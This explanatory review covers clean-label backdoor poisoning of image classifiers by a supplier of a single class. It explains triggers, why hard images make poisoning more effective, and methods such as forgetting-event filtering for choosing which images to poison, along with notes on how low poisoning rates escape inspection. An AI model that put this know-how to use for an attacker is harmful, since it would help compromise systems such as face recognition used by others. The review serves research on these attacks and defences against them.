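# Clean-label backdoor poisoning by a supplier of one class: how the images to poison are chosen without knowledge of the victim model

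## What is a clean-label backdoor, and what can a supplier of one class do?

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "bird" or "truck". With a backdoor, it outputs a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, whatever else the picture shows. The class with that label is the target class. On pictures without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant the rule by tampering with training data alone, which is called data poisoning, so any outside party who contributes training images is a possible attacker.

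*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who supplies images of only one class, leaves their labels correct, and knows neither the victim's model nor the other classes in the dataset. Apart from the trigger, the attacker's main choice is which few images to alter. Most earlier attacks chose them at random. In one experiment, with 500 altered images in a training set of 50,000, choosing the images deliberately instead of at random raised the share of triggered test images classified as the target class from 45% to 92%.

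### From the training data into use

A classifier learns from labeled images. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. Any pattern in the images that predicts the label helps reduce the loss, whether it is a beak or a small square that somebody pasted into a corner. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides a backdoor attack into three steps. First, the attacker adds a trigger, such as the pasted square, to a small number of images. Second, the attacker mixes these into a clean training set and releases it, and the victim downloads the set and trains a model on it. Third, once the model is in service, the attacker presents an input that carries the trigger, and the model assigns it the label the attacker chose.

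The best-known example is a classifier for US road signs that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*. It mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The customer had outsourced the training, so the attacker could change the data, the settings of the learning algorithm or even the finished parameters directly. In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that access to the data is enough. With 115 poisoned images, the model assigned more than 97% of triggered inputs to the target class, and its accuracy on normal test data stayed close to that of a clean model.

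A victim who tests the finished model on held-out images sees nothing wrong, because nobody put the trigger on those images. To use the backdoor, the attacker needs some access to the inputs that the deployed model receives. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, use this requirement to separate backdoors from other kinds of poisoning, since an attacker who only wants to spoil the training needs no such access. The advantage for the attacker is that one trigger pattern works on practically any input and on different models trained on the same data. Adversarial examples, a better-known way of fooling a classifier, usually require a separate calculation for each image.

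### Dirty labels and clean labels

In the original form of the attack, called a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target class. For example, the attacker adds a small square to the corner of a truck photograph and labels the photograph "bird". Nothing else in the photograph predicts "bird", so the model quickly learns to associate the square with that label. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong.

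Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily such images can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 carried a trigger and, in most cases, a wrong label. A mislabelled image tends to have a high loss because the classifier gives its label a low probability. Among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This first pass missed about 80 poisoned images, but an inspector who noticed the same square in the corner of 20 mislabelled images could then search the rest of the training set for it.

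In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a bird with a trigger on it keeps the label "bird". Turner and colleagues define an attack as clean-label if every poisoned image looks correctly labelled to a person. An inspector who checks each label against its picture will therefore find no errors. The trigger may still be visible. The black-and-white corner pattern from BadNets is easy to see on a natural photograph, so Turner and colleagues later designed a fainter version.

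Clean-label attacks tend to need many more poisoned images than dirty-label ones, because a correctly labeled picture of a bird already contains what a model needs to predict "bird", with or without a trigger. An attacker who supplies a single class could still mislabel images by including pictures of other classes in the delivery. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this option because they consider it easier to detect, which seems reasonable, since pictures of trucks would stand out in a delivery meant to contain only one species of plant.

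### Three triggers

Nguyen and colleagues run most of their experiments with three triggers from earlier work, and the differences between them matter for the results.

The BadNets trigger, named after the paper, is a small patch that replaces or changes a few pixels. Nguyen and colleagues use a checkerboard pattern, and Li and colleagues use a 2×2-pixel square.

Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. If *x* is the image, *t* the overlaid picture and α the blend ratio, the result is (1 − α)·*x* + α·*t*. Nguyen and colleagues overlay a picture of Hello Kitty with α = 0.2, so a pixel of brightness 100 under a Hello Kitty pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120.

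SIG adds a sinusoidal signal, which shows up as faint, regular stripes across the image. Mauro Barni, Kassem Kallas and Benedetta Tondi proposed it in 2019, and it is the only one of the three originally designed for clean-label poisoning.

### The single-class supplier

Security researchers call the set of assumptions about an attacker a threat model. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs out under goal, capability and knowledge.

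The attacker wants a model that works normally on ordinary images but outputs the target class when the trigger is present. One example is a face recognition system that identifies people and grants them permissions. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the poisoned system may give full authority to anyone who wears them.

The attacker is one of several data suppliers and controls the images of one class. In the face recognition case, each person submits their own photographs for enrolment, so a malicious user can alter only those. Similarly, the victim may build a plant species classifier by asking a supplier in each region for pictures of the species that grows only there. Privacy rules can create the same arrangement if they allow only the provider of a class to see its data. The attacker could also be an outsider who has broken into a supplier's storage. In all these cases, the attacker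 can add the trigger to images of the supplied class but cannot change the rest of the dataset.

The strictest assumptions concern what the attacker knows. The attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, the training procedure or any other supplier's data. In one variant, the attacker has some out-of-distribution (OOD) images, meaning images from outside the victim's dataset. These can be quite unlike the victim's images. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has pictures of churches, cassette players and garbage trucks while the victim is building a classifier for traffic signs.

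In symbols, let *S* be the set of target-class images and *m* the number of images that the attacker is prepared to alter. The attacker picks a subset *S′* of *S* with *m* members and applies the trigger function *T*, which turns an image *x* into the same image with the trigger on it, *T*(*x*). The other images in *S* stay as they are. The victim merges all of *S* with the data from the other suppliers and trains a model *f* on the combined set. The attacker wants two things to hold for any test image *x* with correct label *y*:

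*f*(*x*) = *y*  and  *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ is the label of the target class. With the trigger and the number *m* fixed, the only thing left to vary is *S′*. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to pick 500 images out of 5,000, so nobody could find the best subset by trial even with the victim's model at hand, and this attacker doesn't have it. What the attacker needs is some way to score images one by one.

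### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten everyday classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The target class in these experiments is class 0, aeroplanes, which has 5,000 training images. GTSRB contains 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes of very unequal size, and the target class has 1,500 of them. PubFig contains the faces of public figures. Nguyen and colleagues used the 50 people with the most pictures, which gave them 5,212 training images, including 322 of the person they chose as the target.

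The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the victim model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "aeroplane", 9,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images show something else, and an ASR of 60% means that the model labels 5,400 of them as aeroplanes once they carry the trigger. Turner and colleagues count only images from outside the target class, as this example does, and so do Li and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues do not state this exclusion in their definition. If the count includes real aeroplanes, a trigger with no effect still scores about 10%, so an ASR of that size is not evidence of a backdoor.

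Clean accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues call benign accuracy, is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. A victim who measures only clean accuracy can miss a backdoor. In one baseline run, Nguyen and colleagues put the SIG trigger on 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and trained ResNet18, a widely used image network. Clean accuracy was 94.60%, which is normal for this network, but the ASR was 60.54%.

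Authors use "poisoning rate" to mean either the share of the target class that the attacker alters or the share of the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, 10% of the target class is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. In GTSRB, 10% of the target class is 150 images, or 0.38% of the training set. In PubFig, the lowest rate that Nguyen and colleagues report is 20% of the target class, which is about 64 photographs, or 1.2% of the training set.

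Poisoning rates are easy to miscompare between papers because some are percentages of the whole dataset and others are percentages of one class. Li and colleagues report a single-class experiment on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 2%, and Nguyen and colleagues report theirs at up to 20%, but the 2% and the 20% both amount to 1,000 altered images. The choice of denominator also affects how well hidden the attack looks. Nguyen and colleagues describe their rates as extremely small and very hard for a human to spot. This is plausible for someone who samples the whole dataset at random, since at the middle setting one CIFAR-10 image in a hundred carries the trigger. Someone who inspects the dataset class by class would find the trigger in one in ten aeroplane images.

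### How this attacker compares with others

Li and colleagues had earlier objected that most backdoor research assumes the attacker can see the entire training set. They divided more realistic attacks into three types, according to how the attacker's data is limited. In a number-constrained attack, the attacker has a smaller sample of the same kind of data as everyone else, covering every class. In a class-constrained attack, some classes are missing from the attacker's data. In a domain-constrained attack, the attacker's images come from a different source and look different, such as large web photographs of cars instead of CIFAR-10 thumbnails.

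The single-class supplier is the most restricted class-constrained attacker, with only one class available. In the clean-label version, that class must be the target. Li and colleagues also tested the dirty-label version, in which the attacker holds one class other than the target and relabels its images. At equal numbers of poisoned images, the number-constrained attack worked best, followed by the dirty-label single-class attack and then the clean-label single-class attack.

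Even so, their attacker knows a little more than the one in *Wicked Oddities*. Li and colleagues allow the attacker general knowledge of the task's class labels, and some of their methods depend on it. To erase an image's natural content, they use CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and give it a short phrase naming each class in the victim's dataset. A supplier who didn't know the other classes could not write those phrases.

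Older clean-label attacks require far more. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues makes target-class images harder to classify, either by adding small calculated distortions or by blending them towards another class with a generative model, and then adds the trigger. The hidden-trigger attack (Aniruddha Saha and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes a target-class image so that a neural network represents it almost as it would a triggered image from another class. Sleeper Agent, by Hossein Souri and colleagues, searches for image changes that push the model's parameters during training in the same direction as openly mislabelled poison would. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for data from the other classes by computing a trigger suited to the target class.

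| Attack | Images the attacker needs | What the attacker must know about the victim's model |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Samples from all classes | Architecture and training procedure, in the main setting |
| Hidden-trigger | Target class and another class; all classes if the victim trains from scratch | The pretrained network that the victim will fine-tune |
| Sleeper Agent | All classes | The model itself, or several stand-ins for it |
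| Narcissus | Target class, plus public images related to the task | Nothing beyond the general task, such as face recognition |
| Selection by Nguyen and colleagues | Target class; OOD images in one variant | Nothing; one variant uses a public pretrained network |

The entries for the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent follow a comparison that Zeng and colleagues made to show the advantages of their own method, and it is slightly unfair to the other attacks. For instance, they say that the label-consistent attack requires data from the non-target classes. Turner and colleagues did generally assume this, but they also tested a weaker attacker who has only a different dataset and targets a different architecture. Still, the standard clean-label attacks before Narcissus relied on a model of the whole task, which can't be built from one class alone. Zeng and colleagues also note that the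 hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent work for only one source class at a time, so a trigger built to make a model classify cats as aeroplanes does not work on ships. The attacks of Nguyen and colleagues are meant to work on all source classes at once.

### What the attacker still has

A supplier of one class has limited information but still has some advantages. The first is that the attack makes the model predict the same class that the supplier controls. Someone who wants strangers to pass as a particular employee needs only that employee's enrolment photographs. This also limits the attack, because a supplier of images of one plant species can make the model classify other plants as that species, but not as a third species.

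The supplier's second advantage is that it controls the whole class and can look through all of it before choosing which images to poison. This helps but is not essential. Nguyen and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-10 experiment, using the SIG trigger and poisoning 5% of the target class, for an attacker who could access only a fifth of the class. Deliberate selection gave an ASR of 69%, compared with 45% for random selection. With access to the full class, deliberate selection gave 76% and random selection 50%. The experiment covers only one dataset and one trigger, but it suggests that an attacker who shares a class with honest suppliers is not much worse off.

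The attacker must also be able to show the trigger to the finished model, and the difficulty depends on how images reach it. An attacker who uploads pictures to a service can add any of the three triggers with ordinary software. One who has to walk past a camera can wear a patch, but cannot easily lay stripes or a faint Hello Kitty over the whole frame. The sunglasses are an illustration; in their face recognition experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added the SIG stripes to the image files. Zeng and colleagues claim the first clean-label attack that works reliably with a trigger on physical objects, and they list the earlier clean-label methods as unable to do this.

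## Why does poisoning random images of the target class work poorly?

In a correctly labelled image of a bird, both the bird and the trigger predict the label. Thousands of other training images show birds and only a few contain the trigger, so the model learns to recognise birds well, and learning the trigger too would barely improve its predictions on the training images.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much less effective this makes the attack. They poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images, a number equal to 0.5% of the target class, birds. When they put the BadNets trigger on images from other classes and changed the labels, the ASR was 88%. When they put it on correctly labelled birds, the ASR was 2.6%, against 0.4% for a model trained on clean data. With the Blended trigger, the ASR was 78% with changed labels and 1.4% with correctly labelled birds.

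Poisoning more images raises the attack success rate (ASR) only slowly. Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images and tried different target classes. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the images in the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class.

### Making the natural content harder to learn

Turner and colleagues concluded that a poisoned image must be hard to classify without its trigger, and they based both versions of their label-consistent attack on this idea.

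The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), *G*, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Turner and colleagues look for the list *z*₁ whose output is closest to the target-class image, and the list *z*₂ whose output is closest to an image of another class. They then generate an image from a mixture of the two lists, *G*(τ*z*₁ + (1 − τ)*z*₂), where τ sets the proportions. An image of a frog mixed with a little horse still looks like a frog to a person, but is less typical of frogs to a model.

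The other method starts from a separately trained classifier and searches for the small change to the image that raises this classifier's loss the most:

*x*_adv = the *x′* with the highest loss, among all *x′* within distance ε of *x*.

People normally use such distortions to fool a trained model. Here they make an image harder to learn. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model, because distortions computed on one network often work on another. Raising the distortion limit ε makes the image harder still to learn, but at some point the picture looks wrong to a person and the attack is no longer clean-label.

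Turner and colleagues report that both methods produce working backdoors. This is good evidence that content and trigger compete, since the labels stayed correct and the main change was how easily a model could recognise the picture. But making images harder to recognise does not make up for poisoning very few of them. In the 25-image test by Zeng and colleagues, the version with calculated distortions reached an ASR of only 3.2%, compared with 2.6% for unmodified birds.

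Training pipelines often crop and flip images at random, which also hinders the attack because it can move a corner trigger or cut it off. Turner and colleagues therefore copied the trigger into all four corners.

### How many random images are enough?

Zeng and colleagues also tested BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues at increasing poisoning rates to see when arbitrary triggers begin to work. None did well when less than about 1% of the target class was poisoned, but all had an attack success rate above 90% when 70% of the class was poisoned, or 3,500 of the 5,000 bird images.

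By then, a victim could easily notice the attack by comparing accuracy class by class. Accuracy on ordinary bird images had fallen from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. Such a drop would be expected if most of the bird training images carried the trigger, because the model could then learn the label from the trigger and had fewer clean birds to learn from.

The 70% figure describes near-complete success for one target class under one training recipe, and is not a general threshold. With aeroplanes as the target, Nguyen and colleagues put the BadNets trigger on a random 20% of the class and got an ASR of 78% on ResNet18, much better than the results of Turner and colleagues at 25% would suggest. The experiments differ in target class, trigger design and training, and any of these could account for the gap. In both, random selection needs hundreds or thousands of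 images where a dirty-label attack needs dozens.

### An illustration with two features

A small calculation shows how the competition works. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what happens inside an image network.

Suppose a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, separates aeroplanes from everything else using two features of each image. The feature *c* measures how much the image looks like an aeroplane, and is negative if it looks like something else. The feature *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The model computes the weighted sum *z* = *w*_c·*c* + *w*_t·*t* and converts it into a probability that the image is an aeroplane, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

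For an image labelled "aeroplane", the loss is *L* = −ln *p*. The slope of this loss with respect to *z* is −(1 − *p*), and *z* depends on the trigger weight through *t*, so the gradient on the trigger weight is

∂*L*/∂*w*_t = −(1 − *p*)·*t*.

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so a triggered aeroplane raises *w*_t in proportion to 1 − *p*, and an aeroplane without the trigger leaves *w*_t unchanged. An easy image, to which the model gives a probability of 0.98, contributes 0.02. A hard image with a probability of 0.40 contributes 0.60, thirty times as much. At these values, 17 hard images raise the trigger weight about as far in one pass as 500 easy ones. More generally, Turner and colleagues note that with the usual loss functions, inputs on which the model does badly have more influence on training.

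The difference between easy and hard images emerges during training. If all weights start at zero, every image has *p* = 0.5 and all triggered images initially contribute equally to the trigger weight. But with 10% of the class poisoned, the 4,500 aeroplanes without a trigger help to train the class weight *w*_c. As *w*_c grows, the typical triggered aeroplanes reach a high *p* through their content alone and stop contributing to the trigger weight.

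The model has to learn the trigger strongly, because the attacker will use it on images of other classes. In clean-label training, the trigger appears only on aeroplanes, where the content usually supports the same label. On a truck, the content counts against "aeroplane", and the trigger weight has to outweigh it. The table shows how much different poisoned images contribute to the trigger weight if the class weight stays fixed and training continues until the image reaches *p* = 0.98.

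| Poisoned image, labelled "aeroplane" | *p* from content alone | Initial push on the trigger weight (1 − *p*) | Trigger weight needed for *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy aeroplane | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hard aeroplane | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.3 |
| Truck (dirty-label) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

Suppose the attacker puts the trigger on a test picture of a truck to which the model would otherwise give a 0.02 probability of being an aeroplane. A trigger weight of 4.3 raises the probability to 0.60, and the attack succeeds. If the truck is more distinctive and starts at 0.001, the same weight raises it only to 0.07, while a weight of 7.8 raises it to 0.71. Poisoning hard images therefore makes a clean-label attack more effective, though still not quite as effective as a dirty-label one, while poisoning easy images hardly helps.

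The linear analysis fails in several ways for a deep network. A deep network learns its own features, and the gradient on its parameters is the prediction error multiplied by a factor that depends on the image. Two images with the same *p* can therefore change the network's response to the trigger by different amounts. A large network can also memorise the unusual details of a hard image, which lowers the loss without using the trigger. The analysis also assumes that the trigger adds the same amount to *z* in every image, which need not be true in a deep network.

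### Measuring difficulty

The quantity 1 − *p* is close to the EL2N score, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) used in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* to find which training images a model could do without. The score is the length of the error vector, averaged over several training runs. The error vector is the list of differences between the probabilities a model outputs and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others.

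With two classes, the error vector has the entries −(1 − *p*) and 1 − *p*, so its length is √2·(1 − *p*). With ten classes, the length also depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability over the nine wrong classes. It is about 1.05·(1 − *p*) if the distribution is even, and 1.41·(1 − *p*) if it all goes to one class. An image with *p* = 0.98 scores between 0.02 and 0.03, and an image with *p* = 0.40 between 0.63 and 0.85. EL2N and the push on the trigger weight differ only by this modest factor.

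In CIFAR-10, the lowest-scoring images are plain examples of their class from typical angles. The highest-scoring ones are blurrier, show the object from a strange angle or have an unexpected background. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) reports that that paper's results replicate overall, except those for a different score, GraNd, when computed on a network before any training. Attackers who can see the whole training set have used several other difficulty scores.

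### Does poisoning harder images work better?

Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that randomly chosen images mostly share their features with the rest of the class, and that an image with unusual features would leave the model more dependent on the trigger. To test this, they ranked the 5,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes by difficulty, as measured by EL2N, and drew four sets of 500 images (10% of the class) from above the 0th, 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles. They added the SIG trigger to each set and trained a ResNet18 on each resulting dataset. The attack success rate rose with the difficulty of the images. It also rose when they repeated the ranking with their own score, which does not require data from the other classes.

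Nguyen and colleagues plot the CIFAR-10 result without printing the values, and they don't say how they drew the sets. Only 500 images lie above the 90th percentile, so the last set must be the hardest tenth of the class. The set for the 0th percentile presumably contains the easiest images, because a random draw from everything above that percentile would be the same as random selection, which the plot shows as a separate line.

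On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the same trigger had an ASR of 2.9% with easy images, 13.8% with random ones and 38.5% with hard ones. The intermediate result for random images is what one would expect if a random sample contains mostly easy images and a few hard ones that account for most of the attack's success.

These experiments show that poisoning works better on harder images, but they don't show why. Hard images also differ from easy ones in other ways. For example, faint stripes might stand out more on a blurry picture. The experiments of Turner and colleagues help separate difficulty from these other differences because they made given images harder instead of picking different ones. Together, the results make a reasonable case that difficulty itself matters, though the evidence comes mostly from small photographs.

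A single-class supplier also cannot compute the EL2N ranking, because it requires a model trained on all classes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that using the ranking violates their threat model.

### Entangled features

Li and colleagues give a related explanation, which includes an effect that the two-feature calculation cannot represent. A neural network tends to use every available feature, so its response to a poisoned image depends on the natural content and the trigger together, which they call entanglement. This is a problem when the attacker later puts the trigger on images with different content. The network may have learned something closer to "aeroplane shapes with stripes" than to "stripes", and a truck with stripes matches only half of that.

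They support this with three observations, one of which concerns the choice of trigger. In tests on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, another common image network, BadNets and Blended performed about equally well when the attacker could poison images from every class, but BadNets did much better when the attacker's data was limited. Li and colleagues think this is because the Blended trigger is itself a natural picture, which shares more features with the images beneath it than BadNets' 2×2-pixel patch does.

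The CIFAR-10 results of Nguyen and colleagues fit this explanation. When a random 10% of the class was poisoned, BadNets reached 78% on VGG19 and Blended reached 24%. On traffic signs the order reverses, with 6% for BadNets and 26% for Blended, so similarity to natural images cannot fully explain the results.

A further observation is their ranking of attackers, which puts the clean-label single-class supplier last. Li and colleagues explain it by comparing what accompanies the trigger during training and in use, here from the most successful attacker to the least:

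- If the attacker has images of every class, the trigger appears with the same mixture of content in both phases.
- If the attacker has only frogs and labels them "fish", the trigger appears with frogs during training but with all kinds of content in use.
- If the attacker has only fish and labels them correctly, the same mismatch arises, and the fish content also competes with the trigger. The clean fish, which outnumber the poisoned ones, teach the model that fish shapes alone predict "fish".

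Turner and colleagues described the competition in the last case. It does not arise with the mislabelled frogs, because the clean frogs in the training set are labelled "frog", so frog shapes don't help the model predict "fish". The gap between the attacker with every class and the one with only frogs therefore needs another explanation, and the mismatch in content is a plausible one.

Li and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that influenced a prediction, to a model poisoned with BadNets. The model was trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The maps differed considerably between images carrying the same trigger, whereas a model that relied on the trigger alone should have produced similar maps. This is their weakest evidence, because it rests on a visual comparison of examples and Grad-CAM maps are approximate.

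On both accounts, the poisoned images should have little content typical of the target class, which is why Li and colleagues use CLIP to suppress that content. If the entanglement account is right, variety should also help. When the poisoned aeroplanes are unusual in many different ways, the trigger appears with more varied content during training, which is closer to how the attacker will use it. The percentile experiment cannot test this because it ranks images only by difficulty.

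### What the theory covers

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, derive what they believe are the first generalisation bounds for backdoor attacks. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, given how well it fits its training data. Their bounds hold for any training algorithm and cover both of the attacker's aims.

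The first bound concerns ordinary images. If the attacker poisons a share α of the target class in a training set of *N* images, then with high probability

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × error on the poisoned training set + a term that shrinks like 1/√*N*.

The factor in front rises from 4.2 when α is 10% to 8.7 when α is 70%. This increase is consistent with the loss of accuracy that Zeng and colleagues saw at high poisoning rates, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of that loss, since the factor is 4 even without poisoning.

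The bound for triggered images is harder to obtain. The training set contains no triggered truck labelled "aeroplane", so a model can fit every training image perfectly and still classify triggered trucks as trucks. Yu and colleagues therefore need three conditions on the trigger:

- A model trained on clean data must give target-class images a low probability of belonging to their class once the trigger is on them. Yu and colleagues call the average of this probability, or an upper limit on it, ε.
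- The trigger must look similar on images of different classes.
- The trigger must act as a shortcut, so that what the poisoned model has learned about it beyond the clean model is nearly the same with or without the image underneath.

If the conditions hold, the error on triggered images is at most of the order of a main term, the training loss divided by α, plus some other terms. Halving the poisoned share doubles the main term. Some of the other terms measure how far the trigger departs from the conditions, and the rest usually shrink as the dataset grows. The bound uses the loss instead of the error rate, and Yu and colleagues explain that the model must fit the poisoned images very well, not just classify them correctly.

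The condition on ε formalises the claim by Turner and colleagues that poisoned images must be hard to classify from their content. The bound is of little use for simple triggers, because a clean model still recognises most birds with a small square in the corner. This puts ε close to 1, where the bound does not rule out the attack failing completely. Yu and colleagues meet the condition by designing a trigger from calculated distortions that stop a clean model from recognising the class.

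The theoretical work does not vary which images receive the trigger. It assumes that the poisoned images are drawn at random from the target class, and the proof relies on this to extend results from those images to the whole class. Deliberately chosen hard images are not a representative sample, so the bounds as stated do not apply to them. The theory is compatible with the advantage of hard images but does not predict it or its size. So far, the advantage is an empirical pattern with a plausible mechanism.

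## How are useful images chosen when the whole training set is visible?

The first methods for choosing which images to poison assume an attacker with far more access than the single-class supplier. This attacker sees every training image and label, so they can train a model on the whole dataset and observe how it handles each image. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) say they were, as far as they know, the first to make a backdoor more efficient by selecting which images to poison. They noted that random selection implicitly treats all poisoned images as equally useful, and looked for the ones that contribute most.

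### Forgetting events

Their measure comes from research on ordinary training by Mariya Toneva and colleagues (2018). A model passes through its training set many times, and each pass is an epoch. If the model classifies an image correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next, that is a forgetting event. Over *E* epochs, the score of an image *x* with label *y* is

*F*(*x*, *y*) = the number of epochs *s* < *E* with *f*ₛ(*x*) = *y* and *f*ₛ₊₁(*x*) ≠ *y*,

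where *f*ₛ is the model after epoch *s*. If the predictions for an image over six epochs are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, its score is 2. An image that the model learns early and never loses scores 0. By this formula so does an image that the model never learns at all, although it is surely a hard one.

Xia and colleagues used the score in a dirty-label attack with the Blended trigger, counting the target label as correct. If the target is "aeroplane", the model forgets a truck image with the trigger when it classifies the image as an aeroplane and later stops doing so. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 poisoned images and a VGG-16 network, the model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, reports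 that a VGG-13 network never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned images.

To test whether the forgotten images contribute more to the attack, Xia and colleagues removed poisoned images from the training set, starting with the least forgotten. The ASR barely changed until 40% of them were gone, fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, and dropped quickly after that. Removing images at random weakened the attack from the start. The model had never forgotten any of the first 60% removed in order, so the images it never forgets do help the attack, but an attack with 2,500 poisoned images has more of them than it needs.

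### Filtering and updating

It does not work well to put the trigger on a very large number of images, train once and keep the most forgotten. A model that sees many triggered images learns the trigger quickly and rarely forgets any of them. Xia and colleagues found that the number of images forgotten more than once stayed about the same however many they poisoned. When only a few images are poisoned, their scores differ, but most of the candidates have no score.

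Their solution, the filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS), tries out small batches in turn:

1. Draw a random pool of the size the attacker intends to poison, add the trigger and change the labels to the target class.
2. Train a model from scratch on the dataset with this pool in it, and count the forgetting events of each poisoned image.
3. Discard a fixed share of the pool, starting with the images that have the fewest events.
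4. Fill the gaps with new random images, and return to step 2.

Xia and colleagues ran ten rounds and discarded half the pool in each. With a pool of 500, this draws at most 3,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The published procedure ends on step 4, so half of the final pool is random images that were never scored. In the follow-up, reducing the discarded share to a tenth by the last round gave a slightly higher ASR (92.3%) than discarding half every time (91.6%).

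On CIFAR-10, FUS needed between 47% and 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to reach the same ASR. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection, it needed 68% to 74% as many. The comparison gave both methods the same computing time and used the best of three FUS runs and the best of 30 random draws. In these tests, the attacker used the same network and training settings as the victim. When the settings differed, FUS still needed fewer images than random selection, but the range widened to between 41% and 91% as many.

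Xia and colleagues also found that, for the target "truck", FUS picked automobiles more often than any other class. This preference did not explain its success, because random draws with the same mixture of classes did no better than ordinary random draws. In the follow-up, images chosen with a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger also worked well with other triggers, but images chosen with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not. Li, Xia and colleagues conclude that an image's usefulness depends partly on its combination with the trigger. A difficulty score computed on clean images cannot capture this.

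### Cheaper scores

Ten full training runs are a high price for choosing a few hundred images. To shorten the search, Li, Xia and colleagues added a quick first filter. For each image they compute

γ(*x*) = ‖∇*L*(*x* + *k*) − ∇*L*(*x*)‖,

where *k* is the trigger and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A low γ means that adding the trigger hardly changes how the loss responds to small changes in the image. The images that FUS had chosen tended to have a low γ. Yet when Li, Xia and colleagues simply poisoned the 500 images with the lowest γ, the ASR was below that of random selection. Drawing 500 at random from the lowest 5,000 worked better than random selection and better than FUS. Their explanation is that the strict ranking produces a set with too little variety.

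The combined method, FUS++, applies this filter first and then needs two rounds, compared with 15 in the paper's version of FUS, so it clearly saves computing time. The paper's CIFAR-10 results show little difference in attack strength between the two, although it presents FUS++ as the stronger attack. Over 16 combinations of network and training settings, with 500 poisoned images, both methods averaged an ASR of 92.3%, against 87.1% for random selection. FUS++ was ahead of FUS in nine of the 16.

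Nearly all of these tests used dirty labels. In the one clean-label experiment, on CIFAR-10, FUS++ raised the ASR by 7 to 17 percentage points over random selection, again with 500 poisoned images but with a specially optimised trigger. Li, Xia and colleagues also tested attackers who held only part of the training data. With a quarter of it, FUS still averaged an ASR of 89.7%. These attackers had fewer images but presumably still had some from every class, so the experiment does not cover a single-class supplier.

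In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Wu, Han and colleagues kept the rounds of filtering and replacement but changed the score. Their representation distance (RD) is the length of the error vector, as in the EL2N score, but computed for a triggered image and the target label. RD measures the error at a single point in training, so the attacker doesn't need to track the model through a whole training run. Six epochs per round are enough, for a total of 60, compared with 300 for the forgetting-based method they tested against.

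They tested RD only with dirty labels and excluded clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a yellow square as the trigger and poisoning rates of roughly 0.1% of the training set, RD did about as well as forgetting events at the higher rates and better at the lowest. They suspect that forgetting events are too coarse for very small pools, since the counts are whole numbers and many images tie. When the scoring model was trained for more than 15 epochs, the images chosen by RD did worse than random ones. By then the model has already fitted the most influential images, so their errors are small and they look easy.

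### Criteria for clean labels

*Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (Gao et al., 2023) studies which images to poison in clean-label attacks. The attacker ranks the images of the target class by one of three measures of difficulty and poisons the hardest ones.

The first measure is the loss, −ln *p*, which ranks the images in the same order as 1 − *p*, the push on the trigger weight in the two-feature model. The second, gradient norm, is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and it measures how strongly an image would change the model in one training step. For the weights of the final layer, it equals the length of the error vector times the length of the image's feature vector, so it is closely related to EL2N. The remaining measure, forgetting events, is the most effective according to Li, Xia and colleagues.

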